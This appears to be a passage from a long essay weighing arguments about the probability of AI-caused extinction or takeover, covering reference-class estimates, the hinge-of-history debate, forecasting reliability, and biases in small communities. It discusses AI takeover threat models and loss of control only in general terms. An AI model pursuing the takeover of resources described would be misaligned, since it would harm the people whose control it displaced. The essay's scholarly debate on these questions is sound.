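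| Class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Past inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Defective products | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

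The two overall averages differ by a factor of more than 100. The arithmetic mean stays high if any class with a reasonable weight gives a high estimate, while very low estimates sharply lower the geometric mean. For example, two equally weighted estimates of 10 percent and 0.001 percent have an arithmetic mean of about 5 percent and a geometric mean of 0.1 percent.

Forecasters often use the geometric mean to pool several people's judgements, but the arithmetic mean seems better suited to this problem. If someone thinks one reference class is the right guide but doesn't know which, and she weights each class by her probability that it is the right one, the laws of probability imply that she should use the arithmetic mean. That would put the risk near 4 percent, but most of that comes from the species comparison, and someone who considers that comparison irrelevant would end up much lower.

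Freitas-Groff summarized his results as a prior for extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He concluded that AI risk is more than a tiny chance of an enormous loss, but that most of the reference classes do not support a probability of doom above 50%. He called the exercise rough, and at least one figure must be wrong, because his geometric mean for existing AI systems is higher than the highest estimate that went into it.

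Freitas-Groff's estimates for takeover were much higher than those for extinction. Takeover here means the share of resources otherwise available to people that an AI would control. He drew on the share of land that humans use, the share of the economy that governments and companies control, the share of work that machines might do, and how often major inventions transform society. The averages were 16 to 26 percent. This fits the history of our species, which has taken a great deal of land from other animals without wiping most of them out. But a large AI share of the economy could make people richer, so takeover in this sense need not be a disaster. He thought the probability of existential catastrophe should fall between his figures for extinction and takeover.

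Critics of the method call this sort of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that suits its own conclusion. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. He wanted people to adjust the result using other arguments. This defence is modest but sound. His table offers little support for putting the risk at one in a million or at 90 percent, so anyone who does must have some other reason.

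### Counting centuries

Other sceptics compare our century with other centuries, rather than AI with other technologies. They argue that if AI will soon determine humanity's whole future, people alive today live at an extraordinary moment, and most centuries are not extraordinary. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, developed this objection in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He noted that many of his colleagues seemed to put the probability that our century is the most influential ever above 30 percent. His teacher Derek Parfit had called the present era "the hinge of history".

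MacAskill measured a period's influence by how much good an altruist concerned with the distant future could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources then instead of saving them. He considered two reasons why the present might be highly influential. One is that AI or another technology may soon let whoever controls it fix their values in place forever. The other, which he took from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned how to avoid it.

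The basic calculation is short. Suppose that civilization lasts for 10,000 centuries, or a million years, and that each century is equally likely to be the most influential. The prior probability for this one is then 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. To reach 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, a believer needs evidence with this likelihood ratio:

(1/9) ÷ (1/9,999) = 1,111

So the evidence must favour the claim by about 1,100 to 1. In his 2019 post, MacAskill started from an even lower prior of 1 in 100,000, which requires a ratio of roughly 10,000. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he applied the idea to people. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, and the required ratio rises to about 10 million. For comparison, he estimated that a clinical trial just reaching the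 usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3.

MacAskill doubted that the informal arguments about AI could provide as much evidence as thousands of clinical trials. People in many other periods could have believed they were living at the decisive moment, including the early Christians, the Protestant reformers and those who fought in the world wars. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages". The king conquered them, but his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. MacAskill supposed that one ordinary century in a hundred would show signs of being the decisive one. Even if the truly decisive century were certain to show such signs, seeing them would have a likelihood ratio of only 100, enough to raise a the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. After considering other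 evidence, such as today's unusually fast economic growth, he put the probability that this century is the decisive one between 0.1 and 1 percent.

MacAskill argued that the claim was "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but a player who deals out a jumble has no reason to doubt what she sees. If she deals every suit in perfect order, she should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, MacAskill thought that someone whose reasoning places her at the most important moment in history should suspect the reasoning. It could be biased, because nearby events seem larger than distant ones and people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. He added that people had exaggerated the dangers of trains, bicycles and many drugs, though a sceptic may already have counted these among the failed warnings.

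### Disputes over the prior

Much of this depends on assuming that every century has the same chance. Toby Ord, a philosopher who argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the present is unusually dangerous, objected that early centuries should get more weight. Extinction and a permanent fixing of values can each happen only once, and only people who live before such an event have a chance to change its outcome.

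Laplace's rule can give a prior probability for a decisive event this century, but the result depends on when we start counting, which is itself a reference class problem. If no such event has occurred in the 100 centuries or so since farming began, the rule gives a probability of 1 in 102, or about 1 percent, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 would raise it to 10 percent. If we count from the first *Homo sapiens*, some 3,000 centuries ago, the probability falls to 0.03 percent and the required ratio rises to more than 300.

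Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raised the deeper objection that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis differs from Parfit's. Parfit described a time when our species might not survive, whereas MacAskill's claim is about people with an astronomical number of successors. If MacAskill's claim were known to be true, nobody would need to worry about extinction this century, because it implies that humanity will last.

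One could repair the definition by saying only that the *expected* number of successors is huge. But then, as Mogensen pointed out, the tiny prior disappears. If *N* is the number of centuries from now until the end, the prior for this one being the most influential of them is the average of 1/*N*, written E(1/*N*). It is not 1/E(*N*), or one divided by the average length. These can be very different. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last, and a 90 percent chance that 10,000 centuries remain:

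E(1/*N*) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10 percent

1/E(*N*) = 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10,000) ≈ 0.01 percent

If this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential one remaining. In March 2020, MacAskill corrected his post to say that the prior for this century being the most influential is 1/*n* if civilization lasts for *n* centuries. He still focused on the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that a vast future follows. He thought that anyone who believes in the lock-in of values or the time of perils should give that claim a substantial probability.

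Mogensen's point is correct, but it is not a reason for alarm. The 10 percent in the example came from assuming a 10 percent chance of extinction, which is what is in dispute. He shows that the number of future centuries cannot make extinction improbable. Most of those centuries exist only if humanity survives this one, so a sceptic who counts them all has already assumed survival.

MacAskill's second argument did not rely on a prior. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and witches who could summon storms, and had no idea how to help people in the distant future. If our greater knowledge makes us more influential than he was, our descendants should be more influential than us. Mogensen replied that earlier people shaped everything that later people can do, so it is odd to call them less influential. MacAskill avoids this objection by excluding what people achieve through investment,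 and he counts recruiting new altruists as investment. Yet he seems to count spreading good values as direct spending, and Mogensen could find no clear principle behind the distinction.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021) that every view of humanity's future is strange. One view is that people or their machines will begin to spread through the galaxy this century, which people are suspicious of because it sounds strange. A more cautious view is that this will take much longer, even 100,000 years, but we would still live almost at the start of the galaxy's settlement, because the galaxy has existed for more than ten billion years. The third view is that it will never happen, which means that a species that seems close to being able to leave its planet will fail, die out or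 decide not to go.

His reply weakens the case for a general distrust of extraordinary claims about the future. It gives less support to claims about this century in particular, because on the cautious view the decisive time could come in any of the next thousand centuries. MacAskill's 2020 paper similarly argues that being early in history, confined to one planet and growing fast are good reasons to think our era is unusual, but that they apply about equally to the next few centuries.

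MacAskill argued that if a later generation will be better placed to help, altruists should consider saving money for it, recruiting successors and paying for research. He did not want them to abandon work on present dangers. He thought even a 0.1 percent chance that we live at the hinge of history might justify spending significant resources on whatever would be best if we do.

### Should governments use these numbers?

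The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that trying to estimate the probability of existential risk from AI has misled governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar cases, deducing it from a reliable theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They found all three inadequate for AI.

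Counting past cases works for car insurance, where they suggest that using a different set of accidents might change an estimate by 20 percent. They dismissed the classes that others had proposed for AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because these provide no evidence on whether people can build a superintelligent machine or keep it under control. Freitas-Groff's two averages differ by a factor of a hundred, which supports their objection.

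Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by deduction. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor considered the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier than the astronomers' physics. The estimates also don't address whether people could control such a system.

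The remaining way to estimate extinction risk is by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that such estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and that a forecaster's record on elections is little evidence of her skill at predicting an event so unlike them. They also argued that a forecaster could exaggerate every very small risk without her record showing it. In their example, one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, while another knows them too but never gives a figure below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million danger. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the two will seldom disagree, and then by less than a percentage point. Telling them apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

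This argument proves less than their claim that no evidence could ever expose such a forecaster. The test is slow because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter. If someone asked the second forecaster about 500 separate one-in-a-million dangers, she would give each a 1 percent chance, and if she were right, the chance that none occurred would be less than 1 percent. A record of rare events could therefore expose her quite quickly. The harder problem is the one they raised first, that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

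Narayanan and Kapoor based their policy conclusion on the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, which a guess does not provide. They were concerned about proposals such as limits on the open release of AI models, which would heavily burden the people who benefit from those models. They wanted governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help across a range of possible risks, "even if the risk is negligible".

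Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked why they had not written "even if the risk is high". He accused them of treating an unknown probability as a very low one. He also said they had listed reasons why people might exaggerate the danger but none why people might underestimate it, and had ignored the option of judging the technical arguments directly. Byrnes still thought the essay had many good parts and was far better than most writing on the subject.

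Simple arithmetic supports his main point. Someone who cannot tell whether a risk is 0.01 percent or 10 percent, and considers both equally likely, should act as if it were about 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the equal weights are invented too. In a note to their essay, they had defended their one-sided list on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That political position is coherent and may be right, but it concerns who must justify what and doesn't make the risk smaller.

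It also fails to support one of their own claims, that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can forecast such things. Their reasons, given at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), were that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less able to cope with surprises. They preferred policies that help reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to deal with unexpected harms. They also chose a reference class by comparing AI with electricity and the internet, though they did not derive a probability from it.

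Another reader pointed out that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, and a single probability of doom does not include that information, however accurate it is. The risk from asteroids without any human action is at least well defined, but AI has no such baseline because companies try to make their products controllable in the ordinary course of business. To show how a single figure can mislead, the reader imagined that engineers were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth. The chance of an impact would then be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme for that reason.

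## Why would a small online forum have found the most important problem?

MacAskill doubts that our century is the most influential in history, and a similar doubt applies to causes. Only one problem can be the most important in the world, yet many groups claim that theirs is and that nearly everyone else has missed it. On LessWrong, members of the early AI-risk community made this claim about AI. A sceptic can reasonably ask why a small forum should have been right rather than one of the other groups.

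### A hundred supreme causes

Suppose 100 comparable groups each name a different problem as the most important. At most one of them is right, so the probabilities of their claims can't add up to more than 1, and the average claim has a probability of 1 percent or less. A claim that starts at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach an even chance.

This limits only the average probability, so some claims can be far more probable than others. Suppose one group is right and its problem was certain to attract serious attention from scientists, while 9 of the 99 wrong groups' problems also attracted it. The attention then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (9/99), or 11, and raises a problem's probability of being the most important from 1 percent to 10 percent. A sceptic who ignores such differences has to give malaria and nuclear war 1 percent as well.

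The argument also depends on each group claiming that its problem is the most important one. If each group said only that its problem was among the ten most important, ten of them could be right, and their average chance of being right could be as high as 10 percent. Any number of groups could be right that their problem is serious. The calculation therefore matters most to a donor choosing between causes, and is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous. It also overlaps with the record of failed doomsday predictions, since many of the same groups would appear on both lists.

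A 2023 LessWrong thread contains a thought experiment in which the forum's members had focused on the dangers of time travel instead of AI, and had found their own arguments just as persuasive. If they would have become equally convinced either way, their conviction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives an outsider no evidence about AI. But the thought experiment assumes that they would have been equally convinced, which is the point in dispute. Anyone could also see, without reading the forum, that by 2023 several companies were building and selling AI and none was building a time machine. This supports the claim that AI matters, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI could kill everyone, for which outsiders still depended heavily on arguments.

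In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Scott Alexander sorted readers of his blog into five groups by the last digit of their birth dates. Four groups read different essays about AI risk, and the fifth read a placebo, an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on why we may not live in a simulation. This kind of experiment can show whether the essays change minds and which one does it best, but not whether the same readers would have resisted an equally skilful essay about an imaginary danger, because nobody was given one.

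### How a forum could settle on the wrong problem

People on a forum pass on writing that convinces them, which isn't always sound. A forum might have 200 essays, each championing a different problem, with only 2 of the problems deserving it. If the readers are good judges, who accept 90 percent of sound essays and 5 percent of unsound ones, they will accept on average 1.8 sound essays and 9.9 unsound ones. Only about 15 percent of the essays that convince them will be right, but an outsider who hears only about the accepted essays will find all of them impressive.

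The journalist Dylan Matthews suspected that vanity was also a cause. In the summer of 2015 he attended an effective altruism conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, which he described in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, 2015). He admired the movement's work on global poverty and factory farming, but found it very white, very male and full of tech workers. At the risk of overgeneralizing, he wrote, the computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was computer science research. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

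Matthews also disliked their arithmetic. People at the conference told him that even a minute reduction in AI risk outweighed global poverty, because 10^52 future people might depend on it, according to a passage of his that the blogger Matt Ball reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021). In expected value, a one in 10^30 chance of saving that many people is worth 10^22 lives. Matthews objected that this logic could justify almost anything, including paying off a wizard. Groups that rank problems this way will tend to choose the one with the largest stakes, even if the evidence for it is thin.

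Robert Wiblin, an effective altruist, answered the charge of vanity in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015). He said that the early believers in AI risk were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had been relatively resistant. He had been studying genetics and economics himself. He added that the belief was hardly flattering, because most early believers saw no clear solution and thought themselves unqualified to look for one, and many became anxious and despondent. A commenter added that the money in computer science was in business, so a self-serving programmer would prefer to believe in getting rich and donating some of the money.

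Wiblin was describing his own friends and gave no figures, but Matthews remembers meeting a mixed group that weekend, including a philosophy student and a software engineer at PayPal, neither of whom was yet working full-time on AI safety. Alexander gave figures in *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) to show that AI did not dominate the movement. In a survey of 813 effective altruists, 77 had donated to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation, even though the websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicize the survey. He thought AI looked dominant only because every other movement ignored it completely. One of his readers replied that "taking over" describes a trend, which a single survey can't measure. Alexander guessed that the trend was downward, but the movement later devoted much more of its effort to AI.

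A forum can also reach a conclusion because its members wanted it from the start. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, described a sign of this in a 2016 essay, *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. If there are 100 ways to spend the money and the two goals are unrelated, the chance that the same option is best for both is 1 in 100. The chance is higher if the goals are related, but even then the best option for one is usually not the best for the other, just as the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players. Eleanor has good reason to suspect that Oliver started with the opera and looked for reasons afterwards.

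Lewis was mainly criticizing people who had come to believe that the far future mattered overwhelmingly but still concluded that their favourite poverty or animal charity was best. He couldn't think of good examples among far-future causes, and blamed either his own bias or the obscurity of those causes. A commenter on LessWrong soon offered the site itself as an example, since Yudkowsky had created it partly to persuade people that funding safe AI research was the best possible use of resources, and much of the reasoning there seemed to reach that conclusion wherever it began. The commenter didn't necessarily disagree with the conclusion, but found the pattern a little concerning.

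Yudkowsky was already worried about AI when he founded LessWrong, so the forum did not choose the problem by surveying the world's problems. It attracted people who liked the way he reasoned. It is not very surprising that they came to share his worry, and their agreement adds little to whatever arguments he already had.

### Long chains of assumptions

The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the community of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another" until it had left all experience behind, with each link in the chain multiplying our ignorance. He called this an occupational hazard for a community that prides itself on "raw brainpower". His remarks come from an email exchange that the writer Richard Hanania published in March 2023 as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. The blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the passage in *Steven Pinker on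 existential risk*.

The arithmetic partly supports him. MIRI listed five premises behind its worry. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 3 percent. Someone who relies only on these premises and is 90 percent sure of the conclusion must be about 98 percent sure of each premise, which is a high level of confidence for any claim about future machines.

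But 3 percent would still be a frightening chance of extinction. Multiplying can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is. People may judge each premise separately, forgetting that the later ones often become more probable if the earlier ones are true. They may also overlook other routes to the same result. Two independent routes that each have a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster give a 19 percent chance together. The number of steps is also partly the writer's choice, since almost any argument can be divided into two steps or ten. Pinker's complaint is a good reason to distrust near-certainty about doom, but not to treat the risk as negligible.

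His account of the community's history was weaker. He said that it had "jumped the shark" by moving from malaria prevention to filling the galaxy with simulated minds, and Matthews had told a similar story in Vox. In the discussion under *Figure/Ground Illusions*, Alexander replied that people worried about extinction had been among the movement's original core. Carl Shulman added that Toby Ord had written a paper on low-probability risks with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2008, a year before he founded Giving What We Can, a charity to fight poverty. So the movement did not simply drift from sensible causes to strange ones, but people who were worried about extinction from the beginning are also more vulnerable to Lewis's suspicion that the conclusion came first.

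### What being niche is worth

Large institutions are seldom the first to take up a neglected problem, because if they were already working on it, it would not be neglected. Suppose that people at the margins are the first to champion 90 percent of real but neglected problems and 95 percent of imaginary ones. Learning that a cause began at the margins then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. This would lower the probability that the problem is real only slightly, from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent.

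Staying at the margins counts against a cause more than starting there. Suppose 20 percent of real problems are still at the margins after thirty years, compared with 90 percent of imaginary ones. A cause still there then has a likelihood ratio of 0.22. One that has left has a ratio of 80/10, or 8, which would raise a 1 percent probability that the problem is real to about 7.5 percent. These figures are invented, and the ratio for leaving would be lower if the newcomers had merely followed one another. But they illustrate why the objection was weaker in 2007 than it may have seemed, and why it would be a mistake to repeat it unchanged today.

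In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander recalled that when he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had expressed concern, people told him instead that no real experts in the field believed in it. It is reasonable to care more about experts than about celebrities, but if the absence of eminent supporters counted against the idea, their arrival should count at least slightly in its favour.

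Wiblin used the same logic against Matthews. If a critic distrusts computer scientists on AI risk because they benefit from the worry, and distrusts chefs and musicians because they know nothing about it, then nobody's concern can change the critic's mind. He added that the people closest to a technology are naturally the first to notice its dangers, as physicists were with nuclear weapons. A critic could answer that both groups really are poor witnesses. A better witness would be an expert who loses money or status by raising the alarm, and a critic could fairly ask how many of the people who warn about AI do.

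On April 15, 2026, Matthews published *The AI people have been right a lot*, in which he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. In 2015 he had distrusted the worry about AI risk partly because such a small community held it. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists would have issued joint warnings, and banks and insurers would have been preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or had less reason to try. He also admits he was prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism.

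Matthews says his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He doesn't claim that the people he met in 2015 were right about every danger, and they disagreed among themselves about the dangers. Fast progress in AI makes their warnings about extinction more pressing but doesn't confirm them. By 2026 he was also working for a funder of AI safety research, although readers can check how far AI has come without relying on his word. And he revisited this community because it had done well. To learn how far to trust small communities in general, he would have to check how many of the other fringe groups he dismissed in 2015 deserved to be dismissed.

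### When institutions leave important work undone

In an old joke, an economist refuses to believe there is a $20 bill on the pavement, because someone would already have picked it up. The same reasoning casts doubt on any claim to have found a supremely important problem that others have neglected. Yudkowsky tried to work out when this reasoning is correct in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which opens with the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*.

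Yudkowsky thought the economist was right about the stock market. Thousands of well-paid people look for mispriced shares, and anyone who finds one can make a lot of money by trading until the error disappears. But this only works when someone can profit from correcting the error. Most outsiders who think a house is overpriced can't bet against it, so the price can stay too high even if many of them know it is. He concluded that an amateur has almost no chance of outguessing the price of Microsoft shares, but may sometimes notice a mistake that nobody has both the power and the motive to fix.

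Academic research can have similar gaps. In Yudkowsky's simplified model, researchers want citations and the people who fund them want prestige. A project that offers neither may not happen, even if everyone can see that it would do an enormous amount of good per dollar, because an altruistic researcher can't find a funder and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. He wrote that before 2015, a great deal of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into aligning it with human goals. If his model is right, the lack of alignment work doesn't show that there was no useful work to do.

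That seems correct, but it supports the case for AI risk less than it might appear to, because researchers and funders with these motives would also neglect a worthless project. The model brings the likelihood ratio for academic neglect closer to 1, but finding the good projects among the neglected ones requires another argument.

In his sympathetic *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that contrarians have a better chance where bad incentives stop institutions from adopting sensible policies, and where many experts may know that the contrarian is right. AI risk before 2015 doesn't fit this description very well. Wiblin recalled that computer scientists resisted the idea, which suggests that many disagreed with it and were not merely prevented from acting on it. Bad incentives can explain why nobody studied a question carefully,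 but they explain less convincingly why people who had heard the argument thought it was wrong.

Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan. He had concluded from reading economics blogs that the bank was creating too little money, and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank's governors had no financial stake in the country's growth, and no outsider could correct them. In 2013 the bank began to expand the money supply dramatically, and Yudkowsky wrote that output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3 percent in real terms. Aaronson accepted the case as a success for the bloggers.

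In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, posted in February 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that a mistake in this example undermined a key point of the book. In the discussion, one participant put real growth from 2013 to 2017 at only about 1 percent a year. Others thought the bank might never have gone as far as Yudkowsky wanted, which would mean that nobody had tested his view. Either way, the example no longer shows an amateur correctly overruling the experts, and a single example could not have shown how often this happens. Yudkowsky himself called the example cherry-picked, and he mentioned that he had once sided with a contrarian diet writer, Gary Taubes, and turned out to be badly wrong.

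### The worry before the internet

The concern that AI could be dangerous is decades older than LessWrong. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing, who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computers, said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities. He expected them to take control at some stage, and compared this to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being supplanted.

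In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to interfere. He wrote that we should be quite sure the purpose we put into them is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing, described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than any human designs even better ones. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

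None of the three men was a crank, and all of them wrote decades before LessWrong existed, so the social life of an internet forum cannot explain their beliefs. They anticipated several of the main ideas: loss of control, badly specified goals, and machines that improve themselves. But they did not call AI the most important problem in the world or ask donors to put it ahead of malaria, so their work does not support that part of the claim.

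Their eminence also slightly weakens the reply that neglected problems start at the margins. Wiener's warning appeared in one of the world's leading scientific journals, where AI researchers could easily have found it, but for decades most of them did not take it up. They may have had a good reason, since the machines of 1960 were nowhere near dangerous. Even so, experts' neglect of an idea counts against it more if they had a chance to consider it.

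Popular culture also took up the idea. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* pointed to *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), and doubted that the AI safety community deserved credit for making people worry. If the commenter is right, the community has a weaker claim to have found the problem, but there is also less reason to think the worry is peculiar to one forum. A sceptic could reply that an idea that makes a good story is no more likely to be true than one that makes a persuasive essay.

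### When the origin of a belief counts against it

A disreputable origin does not show that a belief is false. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail, and other chemists confirmed it without relying on the dream. Origins matter when a listener has no other way to judge the belief, as with Cegłowski's robed visitors and their UFO.

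Many people have heard the forum's arguments but can't check them all. Lewis compared this to listening to a friendly Christian apologist argue that the evidence favours God's existence. She may be honest, and each of her arguments may be good, but she has probably chosen them to favour her side. An undecided person should therefore discount the case somewhat, even if it seems convincing. Lewis warned against overdoing this, since people who dismiss everyone they consider biased tend to entrench their own opinions.

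He also suggested ways to tell bias from inside knowledge. If insiders know more, they should do better than outsiders on related questions, expert opinion should tend to move towards theirs, and able people should move towards their view more often than away from it. It also shouldn't matter much which idea people meet first. If people who discover the opera before they think about human welfare are far more likely to call the opera the best cause, their enthusiasm for it probably explains their judgement.

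There is some evidence of this kind for AI risk. Wiblin reported that almost everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had first planned to work on something else, such as poverty or factory farming. Holden Karnofsky is a well-documented example. As a charity evaluator, he had been sceptical of MIRI and of the community that introduced him to it. He thought many of MIRI's supporters relied on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he wrote that he had changed his mind fairly dramatically about both AI risk and effective altruism.

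A desire to believe is a less likely explanation for Karnofsky's reversal than for the enthusiasm of someone who joined LessWrong as a teenager. But he changed his mind while working alongside many of the believers, so the arguments may not have been the only influence on him. Converts are also easy to find, because they publish essays about changing their minds. A fair count would have to include the people who read the same arguments and were not persuaded.

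## Can a close-knit community become too sure of itself?

Someone who can't check the arguments about AI may trust them because hundreds of clever people accept them. That agreement is strong evidence if those people reached the conclusion separately, but if most of them followed a few others, or joined because they already agreed, a large community may provide little more evidence than a handful of people.

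### How sensible people can agree on a mistake

In an information cascade, people follow the choices they see others make, so their own choices add no new evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly. In its simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint about which it is, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints. Suppose each hint is right two times in three.

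The first person follows her hint. The second can work out what it was from her choice. If his own hint agrees with it, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Now suppose that both of them adopt, and that the third person's hint is against adopting. The first choice doubles the odds in favour. The second choice could have been a coin toss, so it multiplies them by only 5/4. The third person's own hint then halves them:

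2 × 5/4 × 1/2 = 5/4

The odds still favour adopting, so she adopts despite her hint. She would have adopted whatever her hint was, so her choice gives the fourth person no information. He faces the same calculation and adopts too, as does everyone after him. If the first two people make different choices, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

Until a cascade starts, each new pair of people has a 5/9 chance of starting a correct one, a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one and a 2/9 chance of starting neither. The group therefore eventually settles on the wrong answer about 29 percent of the time (2/7), only slightly better than the 33 percent error rate of one person acting alone. If 101 people voted on their own hints without seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

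In this model, an outsider who sees a hundred people agree should multiply the odds by only 2.5. One independent person's opinion would multiply the odds by 2, and two independent people who agreed would multiply them by 4.

Cascades are also fragile. If someone published one extra hint against adopting, the next person with a hint against would follow her own judgement, and the run would end. Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that if people could see each other's hints as well as their choices, a long enough series of opposing hints would correct a mistaken cascade. So to detect a cascade, one would ask people what they knew before hearing anyone else's opinion.

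### Talking among friends

In group polarisation, people who already lean one way become more extreme after discussing the matter together. Unlike the people in a cascade, they may share everything they know. Suppose five friends each know two arguments for a claim and one against it, and no two friends know the same argument. Each argument for the claim doubles the odds that it is true, and each argument against halves them. Starting from even odds, each friend alone would reach 2 to 1, or 67 percent. After pooling their ten arguments for and five against, they would all reach 32 to 1, or 97 percent. They are right to be so confident if their arguments are a fair sample of those that exist, but not if they became friends because they had read the same books.

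An experimenter could test for this by randomly assigning people to like-minded or mixed groups and recording their opinions before and after they talked. The closest thing for AI risk is a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions.

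Eighty-nine people estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

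The audience also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares took as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But people who had been swept along would also feel more confident. No similar audience spent an hour with a persuasive sceptic, so we can't tell from the survey whether the arguments or the occasion changed people's minds. The survey also measured the effect of one talk, which may differ from the effect of years of conversation among friends. People who already knew a great deal about the subject arrived with estimates similar to the newcomers', which is mild evidence against the idea that long exposure makes people more alarmed. But everyone there had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so even the newcomers may not have been typical.

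### Who joins and who leaves

A community can become unanimous without any member changing their mind after joining. Suppose that 1,000 people read an essay, it persuades 50 of them, and only those 50 join the forum that published it. A survey of the forum would find complete agreement with the essay, even though it did not persuade 95 percent of its readers. If members who later develop doubts leave, the forum will stay unanimous.

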